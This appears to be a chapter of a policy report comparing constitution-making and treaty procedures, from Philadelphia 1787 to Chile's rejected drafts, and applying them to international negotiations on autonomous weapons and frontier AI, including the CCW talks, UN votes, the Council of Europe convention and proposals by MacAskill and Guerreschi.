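The new text also replaced the rule for its own approval. Once nine of the thirteen states ratified it, it would take effect among the ratifying states. It went to specially elected conventions so that state legislatures would not be asked to approve a loss of their own power. Congress passed the text on to the states without endorsing it.

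The lower threshold of nine states took away a reluctant state's option of keeping the old union, although it did not bind a state that refused to join. Suppose a state values the old union at 5, the new one at 3 and being on its own at 1. If all thirteen states must agree, it refuses and keeps the old union. If nine others can leave without it, the state can no longer keep the old union, so it does better to join the new one. The United States and the European Community took away a similar option in 1994, when they withdrew from the old trade agreement.

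In March 1788, Rhode Island's voters rejected the constitution by about eleven to one in a referendum that most supporters boycotted. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify that June, and Virginia and New York followed within five weeks. The new government began work in 1789 without North Carolina and Rhode Island. North Carolina joined that November. Congress began to treat Rhode Island as a foreign country for customs purposes, with temporary exemptions, and in May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. The city of Providence threatened to secede from the state. Rhode Island ratified on 29 May 1790, by 34 votes to 32.

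This pressure worked on a state that had less than 2 percent of the country's population and depended on its neighbours. It would have been much less effective on Virginia, the most populous state, or on New York, which separated New England from the rest. Ratification by nine states was legally enough, but a union without those two would have been far weaker. Supporters won by only ten votes in Virginia and three in New York, and they had to promise to consider amendments, which led to the Bill of Rights. The states that mattered most could therefore still bargain after the convention ended.

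### Arguing, bargaining and secrecy

Elster compares the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly of 1789–1791 to show how secrecy affects how delegates negotiate. Delegates argue when they try to persuade one another with facts or appeals to the common good, and bargain when they use promises and threats. Secrecy makes it easier for them to admit that an opponent has a point, but also to bargain openly for their own side. Elster finds good examples of both in the Philadelphia records.

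The French assembly debated in public, and its speakers always claimed to be defending the public interest. Radicals insisted on roll-call votes and circulated the names of their opponents in Paris, where crowds might punish them. Many delegates voted against their convictions, and Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Governments at the IMO faced a similar problem when a vote on shipping emissions would have shown the United States which of them to punish.

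Elster recommends private committees and public plenary debates, with a deadline so that no group can win by stalling. He would keep the role of experts small, partly because lawyers tend to resist the deliberate ambiguities that a compromise may need. He thinks Spain came close to the right balance in 1978. Its drafting committee met in secret, and the parties could trade concessions on the Church, the provinces and economic policy.

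This advice rests on comparisons of a few assemblies that differed in many other ways. The French delegates, for example, also had royal troops nearby. In a later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster softens his earlier view that a good process should keep out self-interest. He now accepts that delegates may appeal to their own interests if others may do the same. That makes his advice easier to apply to diplomats, whose job is to represent their governments' interests.

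Elster also recommended special assemblies because he expected legislatures to write constitutions that favoured themselves. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, tested this by scoring parliament's powers under each constitution from 0 to 1. Texts written mainly by legislatures averaged 0.37, almost the same as the 0.38 for those written mainly by special assemblies, so the data do not support Elster's suspicion. Texts written mainly by presidents or other executives averaged 0.30, which suggests that parliaments end up weaker when an executive controls the drafting.

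### The European Convention

The European Convention of 2002–2003 is a closer parallel because it drafted a treaty. EU governments normally change the union's founding treaties at intergovernmental conferences, where each can veto the result. At Nice in 2000, Belgium and Portugal threatened to walk out, and governments agreed on a voting rule for ministers that required three majorities at once. A year later they set up a convention to prepare a better text.

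The convention's president was Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former president of France. König and Slapin (2006), in *From Unanimity to Consensus*, count 207 members, including delegates from thirteen countries that hoped to join the EU. Only 66 members could block a consensus:

- the president and two vice-presidents
- 15 representatives of governments
- 30 members of national parliaments
- 16 members of the European Parliament
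- 2 members of the European Commission

Giscard announced at the start that the convention would work by consensus, without voting. Eleven working groups reported to the Praesidium, a steering body that he chaired and that wrote the draft.

König and Slapin asked how much agreement "consensus" had required in practice. They begin with a model in which fifteen delegates stand at points 1 to 15 on a line. The existing treaty is at 1, and higher numbers mean larger changes. The chair, in the middle at 8, proposes a text that the others can accept or refuse.

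If all fifteen must agree, the delegate at 1 blocks any change. If a simple majority is enough, the chair gets 8. If thirteen must agree, the chair needs the delegate at 3, who prefers a text at 4 to the existing treaty but gains nothing from one at 5. The result is therefore 4. The same reasoning gives the results for other thresholds:

| Delegates who must agree | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 to 11 of 15 | 8 |
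| 12 of 15 | 6 |
| 13 of 15 | 4 |
| 14 of 15 | 2 |
| 15 of 15 | 1 |

In this example, raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds does not change the treaty's ambition, but winning the last few votes needed for unanimity reduces it sharply. The exact numbers depend on delegates being evenly spread along the line and on the chair controlling the proposal.

König and Slapin then surveyed 90 of the convention's members about 26 issues and compared their wishes with the final draft. Delegates closest to the existing treaty should have done best under unanimity, and those closest to the median, the middle position on each issue, should have done best under simple majority. In the statistical model, the coefficients for the two distances were almost equal, at 0.34 for distance from the existing treaty and 0.35 for distance from the median. If only one distance had mattered, its coefficient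 should have been 1 and the other's 0. They conclude that the convention worked by "qualified consensus", which needed more than a simple majority but less than unanimity.

The delegates changed the existing rules on 15 of the 26 issues. Their draft gave the EU a foreign minister and a long-term president for meetings of its leaders, planned a smaller Commission, and replaced the triple majority required for votes among ministers with a double majority. Delegates from large countries were no more successful than those from small ones, and delegates from the candidate countries did no worse, although they could not block a consensus. König and Slapin suggest that Giscard and the others took the candidate countries' delegates seriously because their governments would eventually have to accept the treaty.

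The survey shows that the convention did not behave like a body where everyone had a veto, but not exactly how large a majority it needed. One result fits no majority threshold: when König and Slapin asked about lowering the share of votes that ministers needed to pass a law, 52 of the 90 delegates wanted no change, yet the convention made one. Giscard's control of the draft probably explains this better than any voting rule. The comparison with earlier conferences is a little unfair, because convention members knew that governments could still reject what they wrote.

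### The veto returns at ratification

In December 2003 Spain and Poland blocked the draft EU constitution because its double-majority voting rule reduced their voting power. A change of government in Spain helped break the deadlock, and in June 2004 all 25 governments accepted a revised text that kept most of the convention's work.

Every member state then had to ratify the treaty. French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, with 55 percent against, and Dutch voters did so three days later, with 62 percent against. König and Slapin think the convention may have made this failure more likely, because delegates could override people who wanted little change, but governments could not ignore those people at home. Their survey fits this explanation, since difficulties with ratification at home had little influence on who succeeded at the convention. But many French voters were also unhappy with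 their own government and the economy, and a treaty from an ordinary conference might have failed too.

Governments saved most of the constitution's content in an ordinary conference. The Lisbon Treaty, signed in December 2007, amended the existing treaties instead of replacing them. It dropped the word "constitution" and the title of foreign minister but kept the stronger foreign policy post, the long-term president and the double majority. Most governments avoided a referendum this time, but Ireland held one in 2008 and its voters rejected the treaty. They approved it in 2009, after the other governments had promised, among other things, that every country would keep a commissioner. The treaty entered into force in December 2009, eight years after governments had decided to hold the convention.

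The convention did well on depth but much less well on speed. It wrote an ambitious draft in about a year and a half, and governments reused most of that draft after voters rejected it. But it could not remove the national vetoes over ratification, and Ireland used its veto to undo the plan for a smaller Commission.

### South Africa's "sufficient consensus"

South Africa's parties negotiated the end of apartheid in two stages, with a different decision rule for each. From 1991 to 1993, unelected party delegations agreed on an interim constitution by "sufficient consensus". Under this rule, the chairs could declare a decision taken despite some objections if enough parties agreed for the process to continue. In practice, both the African National Congress (ANC), led by Nelson Mandela, and the National Party government had to agree.

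The rule let the talks move ahead without small parties, but the parties it overrode could still cause trouble. Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party, walked out in 1993 after losing an argument over the election date, and a court rejected its challenge to the procedure. Political violence killed thousands of people in these years. Inkatha agreed to take part in the first democratic election only a week before voting began.

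The two main parties also argued over the decision rule for the next stage. The talks broke down in 1992 partly because the ANC would accept a 70 percent threshold for most of the final constitution, while the government wanted 75 percent. They eventually settled on two thirds of an elected 490-member assembly and agreed on 34 principles that the final text had to respect. These principles reassured the white minority before the election gave the ANC a large majority.

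The ANC won 312 seats, 15 short of two thirds, so it needed votes from other parties. Those parties also had a reason to compromise, because if the assembly failed to reach two thirds, the ANC could ultimately take its own draft to a referendum, where 60 percent would be enough. The assembly adopted the constitution in May 1996 by 421 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions, although Inkatha boycotted the assembly. The new Constitutional Court sent the text back because parts of it broke the agreed principles. The court approved a revised version that December, and the constitution is still in force.

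### Chile's two rejected drafts

Chile tried to replace its constitution after mass protests in 2019. The existing text dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, although later governments had amended it heavily. In 2020, 78 percent of voters supported writing a new one.

Chilean voters elected a convention of 155 members in 2021, and every article needed two thirds of the votes. The political right won only 37 seats, well short of the third it needed to block an article. Left-wing parties and independents wrote a long and ambitious draft with wide social rights and greater autonomy for indigenous peoples. In September 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected it.

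The second attempt gave political parties more control. They agreed on basic principles in advance, and a commission of experts chosen by Congress wrote the first draft, which an elected council could change by a three-fifths vote. This time the right won about two thirds of the council's seats and moved the text in its direction. In December 2023, 56 percent of voters rejected that draft too, and the old constitution stayed in force.

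| Assembly | Share of votes needed | Seats held by the dominant side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1994–1996 | 67% | ANC, 64% | Adopted |
| Chile, 2021–2022 | 67% | Left and independents, 76% | Rejected by voters |
| Chile, 2023 | 60% | Right, about 66% | Rejected by voters |

South Africa and the first Chilean convention used the same supermajority threshold with opposite results. A supermajority rule forces a compromise only if no side can reach the threshold alone. South Africa's largest party fell just short of it, while the winning side in Chile could reach it without its main opponents, although its own members often disagreed with one another.

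South Africa and Chile differed in many ways besides the threshold. South Africa did not hold a referendum on its final text. In Chile, fewer than half of voters took part in the 2021 election that chose the drafters, but voting was compulsory in the 2022 referendum, so those who judged the draft included people who had not helped choose the drafters. Treaty negotiators also risk having their text judged by people who did not choose them when parliaments have to ratify it.

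### What larger samples show

Conventions can work quickly. In a companion chapter to Elster's, Blount, Elkins and Ginsburg timed 148 cases of constitution-making since 1789. The average case took about 16 months, and half took 10 months or less. The sample includes only constitutions that came into being, so it leaves out failed attempts like Chile's two.

In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) studied 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. They scored public participation from 0 to 2 in each of three stages, drafting, debate and ratification. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, each extra point of combined participation was associated with a score about 1.2 points higher over the next three years and about 1.7 points higher in years four to six. Participation in drafting mattered most. This contradicts Elster, who had argued that public ratification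 mattered more because drafters moderate their text when they know voters will judge it.

Eisenstadt and colleagues also gave the top drafting score to freely elected special assemblies, so the finding does not mean that citizens must write the text themselves. Because of missing data, the main calculations cover fewer than 80 constitutions. Countries that are already becoming more democratic may choose more open procedures, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway. Most countries with highly participatory processes had been undemocratic beforehand, which makes it less likely that old democracies explain the result, but some of these countries may already have been becoming more democratic.

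In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) compared changes in democracy across countries from 1900 to 2015. They found that agreement on a constitution among politicians with different bases of support helped democracy, mostly in the short term. They expected the effect to fade because the balance of power behind an agreement can shift, and a government can then go back on the bargain. Negretto's article *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy* likewise finds that direct public involvement cannot replace cooperation among elected representatives. South Africa and Chile fit this account quite well.

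The evidence on durability is weaker. Ginsburg and colleagues report that constitutions approved by referendum or by an elected assembly tend to last longer, at least in democracies. But Thailand's participatory constitution of 1997 fell to a coup in 2006. Japan's has lasted since the 1940s, although a small group of American occupation officials drafted its basic form in little more than a week. *The Citizen as Founder* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, 2008) found only limited support for the idea that public ratification makes constitutions last.

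This research covers adopted texts more than failed attempts. In September 1786, delegates from just five states met at Annapolis to discuss trade and could do little except propose the meeting in Philadelphia. Far fewer people have looked for lessons in Annapolis than in Philadelphia. Partlett argues in *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions* that the standard advice to use special assemblies and referendums comes from eighteenth-century America and France. If most successful conventions met in secret, that would be evidence for secrecy only if failed conventions had done so less often.

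### Sovereign states are not provinces

People who write a national constitution usually expect to go on living under one government. The American states had fought a war together and shared a language, debts and a Congress. South Africa's parties distrusted one another deeply, but they could not move to separate countries. Where people can separate, a constitutional dispute may end that way. In Czechoslovakia, the argument over the federation crowded out every other issue, so negotiators had little to trade, and the country split. If the United States and China fail to agree on a treaty, they will remain what they are now, separate countries without one.

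A convention also needs someone with the authority to call it and deal with its result. Congress did this in 1787, and South Africa had a court that could send back the text. Nobody can make states hold the review conference that the UN Charter provides for. Bellion-Jourdan recounts that the Charter's drafters promised one within ten years, as a concession to countries that disliked the great powers' veto. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle and appointed a committee to choose a time and place. The committee kept advising that the time was not right, and it stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

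The largest difference is that a constitution can bind people who voted against it, while a treaty cannot bind a state that rejects it. If Chile's voters had approved either draft, it would have bound everyone in the country. The US Constitution drafted at Philadelphia combined the two approaches. A majority in each state's convention bound the whole state, but nine states could not bind the other four. In that respect the nine-state rule was an ordinary entry-into-force clause, which treaty drafters can easily copy. They would find it much harder to reproduce Rhode Island's dependence on its neighbours. A country with leading AI developers, a large home market and its own army could stay outside a treaty for far longer than Rhode Island stayed outside the Union.

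Sovereign states have held at least one successful founding convention on a world scale. In 1945, fifty countries wrote the UN Charter in San Francisco in two months. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had settled the plan beforehand, including their veto in the Security Council. Many smaller countries disliked the veto but accepted it because they believed there would be no organisation without it. The Charter took effect that October, after all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

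## What AI negotiations have shown so far

Governments have negotiated over AI weapons, human rights and the UN's role, under quite different decision rules. None of their AI talks has produced limits on how capable the systems may become, and they have not yet held a founding conference on AI like the one in San Francisco.

| Talks | Decision rule | Duration | Result | States missing or opposed |
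|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | 13 years so far | Two more years of drafting, legal force undecided | Russia and the US opposed a binding mandate |
| UN draft on AI governance | Simple majority | One autumn session | Non-binding text, approved in committee | The US and the EU objected |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Consensus to create them, a vote to appoint the panel | 11 months from pledge to resolution | Expert reports and regular discussions | The US voted against the panel's members |
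| Council of Europe AI convention | Consensus in practice, with a two-thirds vote available | About two years | Binding treaty with wide exemptions | China and Russia took no part |
| US–China dialogue | Both must agree | Agreed in September 2026 | No agreed limits so far | Every other state |

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. It makes decisions by consensus, and supporters of a landmine ban bypassed it in 1996. Its parties did agree by consensus in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons, which no army had come to rely on.

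Experts met informally on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Its mandate changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding (CCW, 2025). According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), nothing was agreed by consensus until everything was, so a state could reopen any passage until the end. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

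By then more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, were ready to negotiate a treaty, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 50 states asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. The CCW's review conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, could grant a negotiating mandate, but only by consensus.

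### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference lost time because Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the EU speak. Under consensus, a state can use up much of a five-day meeting this way without defending its view on the substance.

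The wording then weakened step by step. The table follows Løvold's (2026) account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
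| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. If so, the supporters were making concessions to someone who could not accept them. They gave up the promise of a binding protocol and later the mention of prohibitions, and Russia still refused the word "negotiate".

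The group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, but the parties will have to decide that by consensus too. They also used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but its object has changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument". This is some progress in five years, though very little for states that had hoped to be writing law by now.

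### What each side wanted

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Russia also relied on its own earlier paper, which said that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling and that the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. But the United States had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate, so its delegates' cooperation did not mean that it wanted a quick result.

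Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side. They argued that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind, and that armies were already using these weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months. States negotiated the nuclear ban in less than half that time, but none of the states with nuclear weapons took part.

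Opinions of the outcome differ. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the result but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

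### Would a vote have helped?

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 128 CCW parties had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 86 votes, so these states could have passed a mandate under that rule even if 12 of them had been non-parties or had changed their minds.

The count probably overstates support somewhat. France and Germany backed the October call for negotiations, but The Guardian's report on the conference listed them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China said it was open to a protocol, but in earlier talks it had defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. A state risks little by sounding willing when it knows that Russia will object. Ebo and Prizeman describe the same pattern in disarmament talks in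 general.

A majority vote would have started negotiations, though without Russia or the United States. The resulting treaty could still be worth having, as the landmine ban was, but it too might lose members. If Russian drones were choosing their own targets, Russia's neighbours might abandon limits on autonomous weapons even sooner than they left the landmine ban.

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now look outside the CCW. The General Assembly is the obvious place, since it can start negotiations by vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution only arranged further consultations, and a government may vote for more talks without wanting a treaty.

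Who held the veto matters most for frontier AI. Russia has a large army but none of the leading AI developers, so limits on frontier AI could work without it. In a consensus forum open to all states, Russia could still block a text that the United States and China had both accepted. The talks also covered weapons that several armies were already using or developing and did not want to give up. Governments may come to see frontier AI the same way, which is a reason to start negotiating early.

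### A majority vote on AI at the UN

Four days after the Geneva conference ended, the UN announced that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) quotes these figures from the UN's press release, but *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42 abstentions. It also lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

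The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of AI for development, calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and leaves out military uses. Much of the opposition was about process. The United States said that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as excuses for delay.

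Some other votes had little to do with Russia. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real say in the rules for AI. Mexico voted yes but asked the UN to respect the mandates it had already given to other AI bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next round of UN discussions.

Excluding abstentions, 58 percent of the votes were in favour. That is enough in a committee, but a two-thirds rule would have required 91 of those 136 votes, 12 more than Russia had. The result is also weak evidence of support for a treaty, since a government could vote yes without taking on any duty.

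Despite opposition from states with leading developers, the Assembly can vote to create a committee, pay for its meetings, commission a study, open negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. But it cannot oblige the United States to inspect a data centre or delay a new model, and the outvoted states could stay away from any talks it launched.

Consensus in the General Assembly can also produce texts that require nothing of states. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States, without a vote. It called for safe and trustworthy AI and for help to developing countries. China and Russia could let it pass because it imposed no obligations on them. The resolution had more political weight than the Russian draft, but neither text limits what developers can do.

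### Experts and a regular discussion

The UN has had more success setting up institutions than making rules. In September 2024, governments pledged to create a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular discussion among states. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025.

The negotiators kept the stakes low. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not government representatives. It summarises research on the opportunities and risks of AI, but does not recommend policies or cover military uses. The Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so delegates need not negotiate a final text. This removes most occasions for a veto but also rules out a binding decision.

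When the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, the United States objected, calling the panel an overreach by the UN. The Assembly appointed them anyway, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. A majority vote worked well here because the panel can produce a report without American consent. It needs scientists, published research and a budget. Its work would be harder if it needed information that AI companies keep secret, such as the results of internal safety tests.

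For frontier AI, the panel could help governments agree on the facts before they argue about limits. The parties to the ozone treaty use expert assessments when they tighten controls, and those assessments made earlier phase-out dates easier to justify. But those parties had already accepted binding controls, which the governments receiving a report on the dangers of advanced AI have not.

### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

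The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest towards binding law. Its committee on AI began work in 2022 and finished a treaty in March 2024. The EU took part, as did eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

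The committee sought consensus. The organisation's foreign ministers, who adopted the text in May 2024, needed only two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Voting rules do little to limit the influence of a state whose participation the others badly want. The non-member countries had no vote, but they had considerable influence because the Europeans wanted a treaty that the United States would sign.

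That influence is clearest in how the convention treats companies. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and others, wanted the duties to apply to public authorities and each country to decide largely for itself how to treat private companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered. Under the compromise, a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the same duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures".

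Other exemptions are just as important for frontier AI. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development are also mostly exempt until a system is tested or used in ways that could affect human rights, so a company could train a much more powerful model without coming under the treaty's main duties. Each party must assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it makes that judgment itself.

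The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Nobody ratified it in the first year. Because the threshold is low and no particular country has to ratify, a single state cannot hold up the treaty as India has held up the test ban. But the treaty could also enter into force without the United States, even though the negotiators had weakened it to accommodate the United States.

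Joe Biden's administration signed the treaty for the United States. Donald Trump's has been much more hostile to international rules, and in September 2025 a White House adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Europeans made lasting changes to the text to get the American signature, but the next administration had no duty to ratify the treaty. They may still have been right to make those changes, since the exemptions also made it easier for several other governments to sign. Still, delegates negotiating with the United States over frontier AI would have reason to ask what they will get in return for concessions if the Senate or a later president rejects the treaty.

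### The United States and China

The two states that matter most to a frontier AI treaty have also talked directly. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible but required little of either side, since neither had announced a plan to do otherwise, and it came with no inspections.

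In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a new dialogue on AI, with a round expected in November, but it is unclear whether officials held that round. Trump and Xi met in the week of the Geneva conference, and the American side said they had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny. A conversation between leaders can give officials permission to negotiate, but it is a poor substitute for working through definitions and inspections.

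A bilateral agreement needs only two governments to accept it, so neither Russia nor a majority of smaller states can block it. It could also cover the training of frontier models, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly does not. But each government can refuse without losing any existing rights, and may think it gains from delay, as in Fearon's model. The two governments would also have to consider developers and chip makers in other countries, which could undermine a limit they had no part in writing.

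Direct talks between the United States and China have so far not changed what either government will accept in other forums. In Geneva, American delegates mentioned the conversation between Trump and Xi but still declined to negotiate a binding treaty on the weapons the two leaders had discussed.

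## Procedures proposed for a frontier AI treaty, tested against the evidence

Governments have so far negotiated on AI under the existing rules of each forum. Several researchers and campaigners have designed procedures specifically for frontier AI, mostly in papers, blog posts and draft treaties. No government has tried any of these, so the best available test is to compare them with what happened when states used similar procedures.

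### A one-month convention during a pause

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes holding a drafting convention at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological development, including the development of AI itself. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks and economic indicators to decide when it had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month, and would host the convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

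The delegates would draft a series of treaties on subjects that have little regulation today. MacAskill's examples include limits on AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still be "calling the shots", and MacAskill thinks a plan that gave other countries more power would be much less feasible.

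A month is short for such a convention but not unreasonable. The conferences that wrote the landmine and nuclear weapons bans took about a month or less, but each covered only one subject, and the states with the most to give up either stayed away or left without getting what they wanted. The UN Charter took two months. MacAskill expects much of the drafting to be done before the convention meets and AI systems to help the delegates during it. He would also allow an extension.

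The bigger difficulty is that MacAskill's plan has no step for ratification after the month ends, and ratification took more than a year even for the landmine ban. Development would resume before the treaties bound anyone, unless states agreed to apply them provisionally, as they did with GATT for decades.

MacAskill argues for handling the issues together because they will arrive at about the same time and affect one another. This reasoning supports a common agenda but doesn't settle whether states must accept all the treaties or can choose among them. Many states will skip the treaties that burden them if they can, as they did with the four ocean conventions of 1958. But if states must accept all the treaties or none, a dispute over space resources could prevent agreement on limits on AI.

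Control of the drafting would also give the United States only limited power, since it would decide what the treaties offered but not whether China accepted them. MacAskill's timing is meant to make China more likely to accept. The convention would meet before any country was far ahead, while rivals could still threaten to steal AI models, cut off essential equipment or use force, so Washington would have reasons to offer them something. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead over China of about seven months, which a one-month pause would not use up. But a later president could drop the promise to pause, much as the Trump administration turned against the kind of international rules that the Biden administration had signed up to.

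### An assembly without vetoes

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten non-governmental organisations. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), he calls for an "intergovernmental constituent assembly" modelled on the Philadelphia convention, in which China, the United States and other strong states would have more decision-making power.

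In Guerreschi's earlier post *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, the first seven states to join would agree on the initial rules, and votes in the assembly would depend on population and GDP. Another of his earlier posts, *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?*, proposes that the charter become binding once 65 percent of the participating states have ratified it. Guerreschi compares this to the ratification of the US Constitution, which required nine of thirteen states, or 69 percent.

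If the weighting counted population and GDP equally, the United States would have roughly 15 percent of the votes and China 17 percent. Together, the two leading AI powers would fall just short of the third needed to block a two-thirds decision. They could still refuse to ratify the charter, and it could not then bind them.

Guerreschi proposed making membership attractive before the superpowers joined. Members would share in a public-private AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion and an eventually independent supply chain. Such benefits could attract members, as market access did in the Uruguay Round, but members would first have to build the laboratory and supply chain, largely without the countries that have the most advanced AI developers and chips.

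The coalition has since changed its strategy and now tries to persuade people close to Trump to support a treaty led by the United States and China. In a 2026 appeal for funding, Guerreschi writes that a perfect treaty with 100 signatories would not matter unless both countries also signed it, and that the decision lies with Trump and Xi. This is a large concession to the view that critical states must be present from the start.

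### What sank the Baruch Plan

The case for an assembly without vetoes relies heavily on the 1946 plan from which the coalition takes its name. Guerreschi's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* claims that the world nearly put nuclear technology under international control, but "the UN Security Council veto impeded it". Little historical evidence supports this claim.

The plan grew out of an American report that J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote in March 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a UN agency would have owned all uranium and other fissionable raw materials and carried out every nuclear activity with military uses. It would have spread its plants among countries so that no state would be left defenceless if the agency collapsed. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy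 history, the report avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the UN in June, added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would have learned Soviet secrets while giving up little, and could then have stopped the process.

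Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons, which only the United States had, destroying existing ones within three months and keeping the veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission could decide by majority, and on 30 December it voted 10 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's main proposals. A newspaper account from the next day, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, confirms that the report included the ban on vetoes.

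The plan won its vote but achieved nothing. The Soviet Union could then use its veto in the Security Council, but a different voting rule there would not have made it hand over its uranium. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives, reports that Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the veto Baruch fought over was "probably strategically worthless", since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

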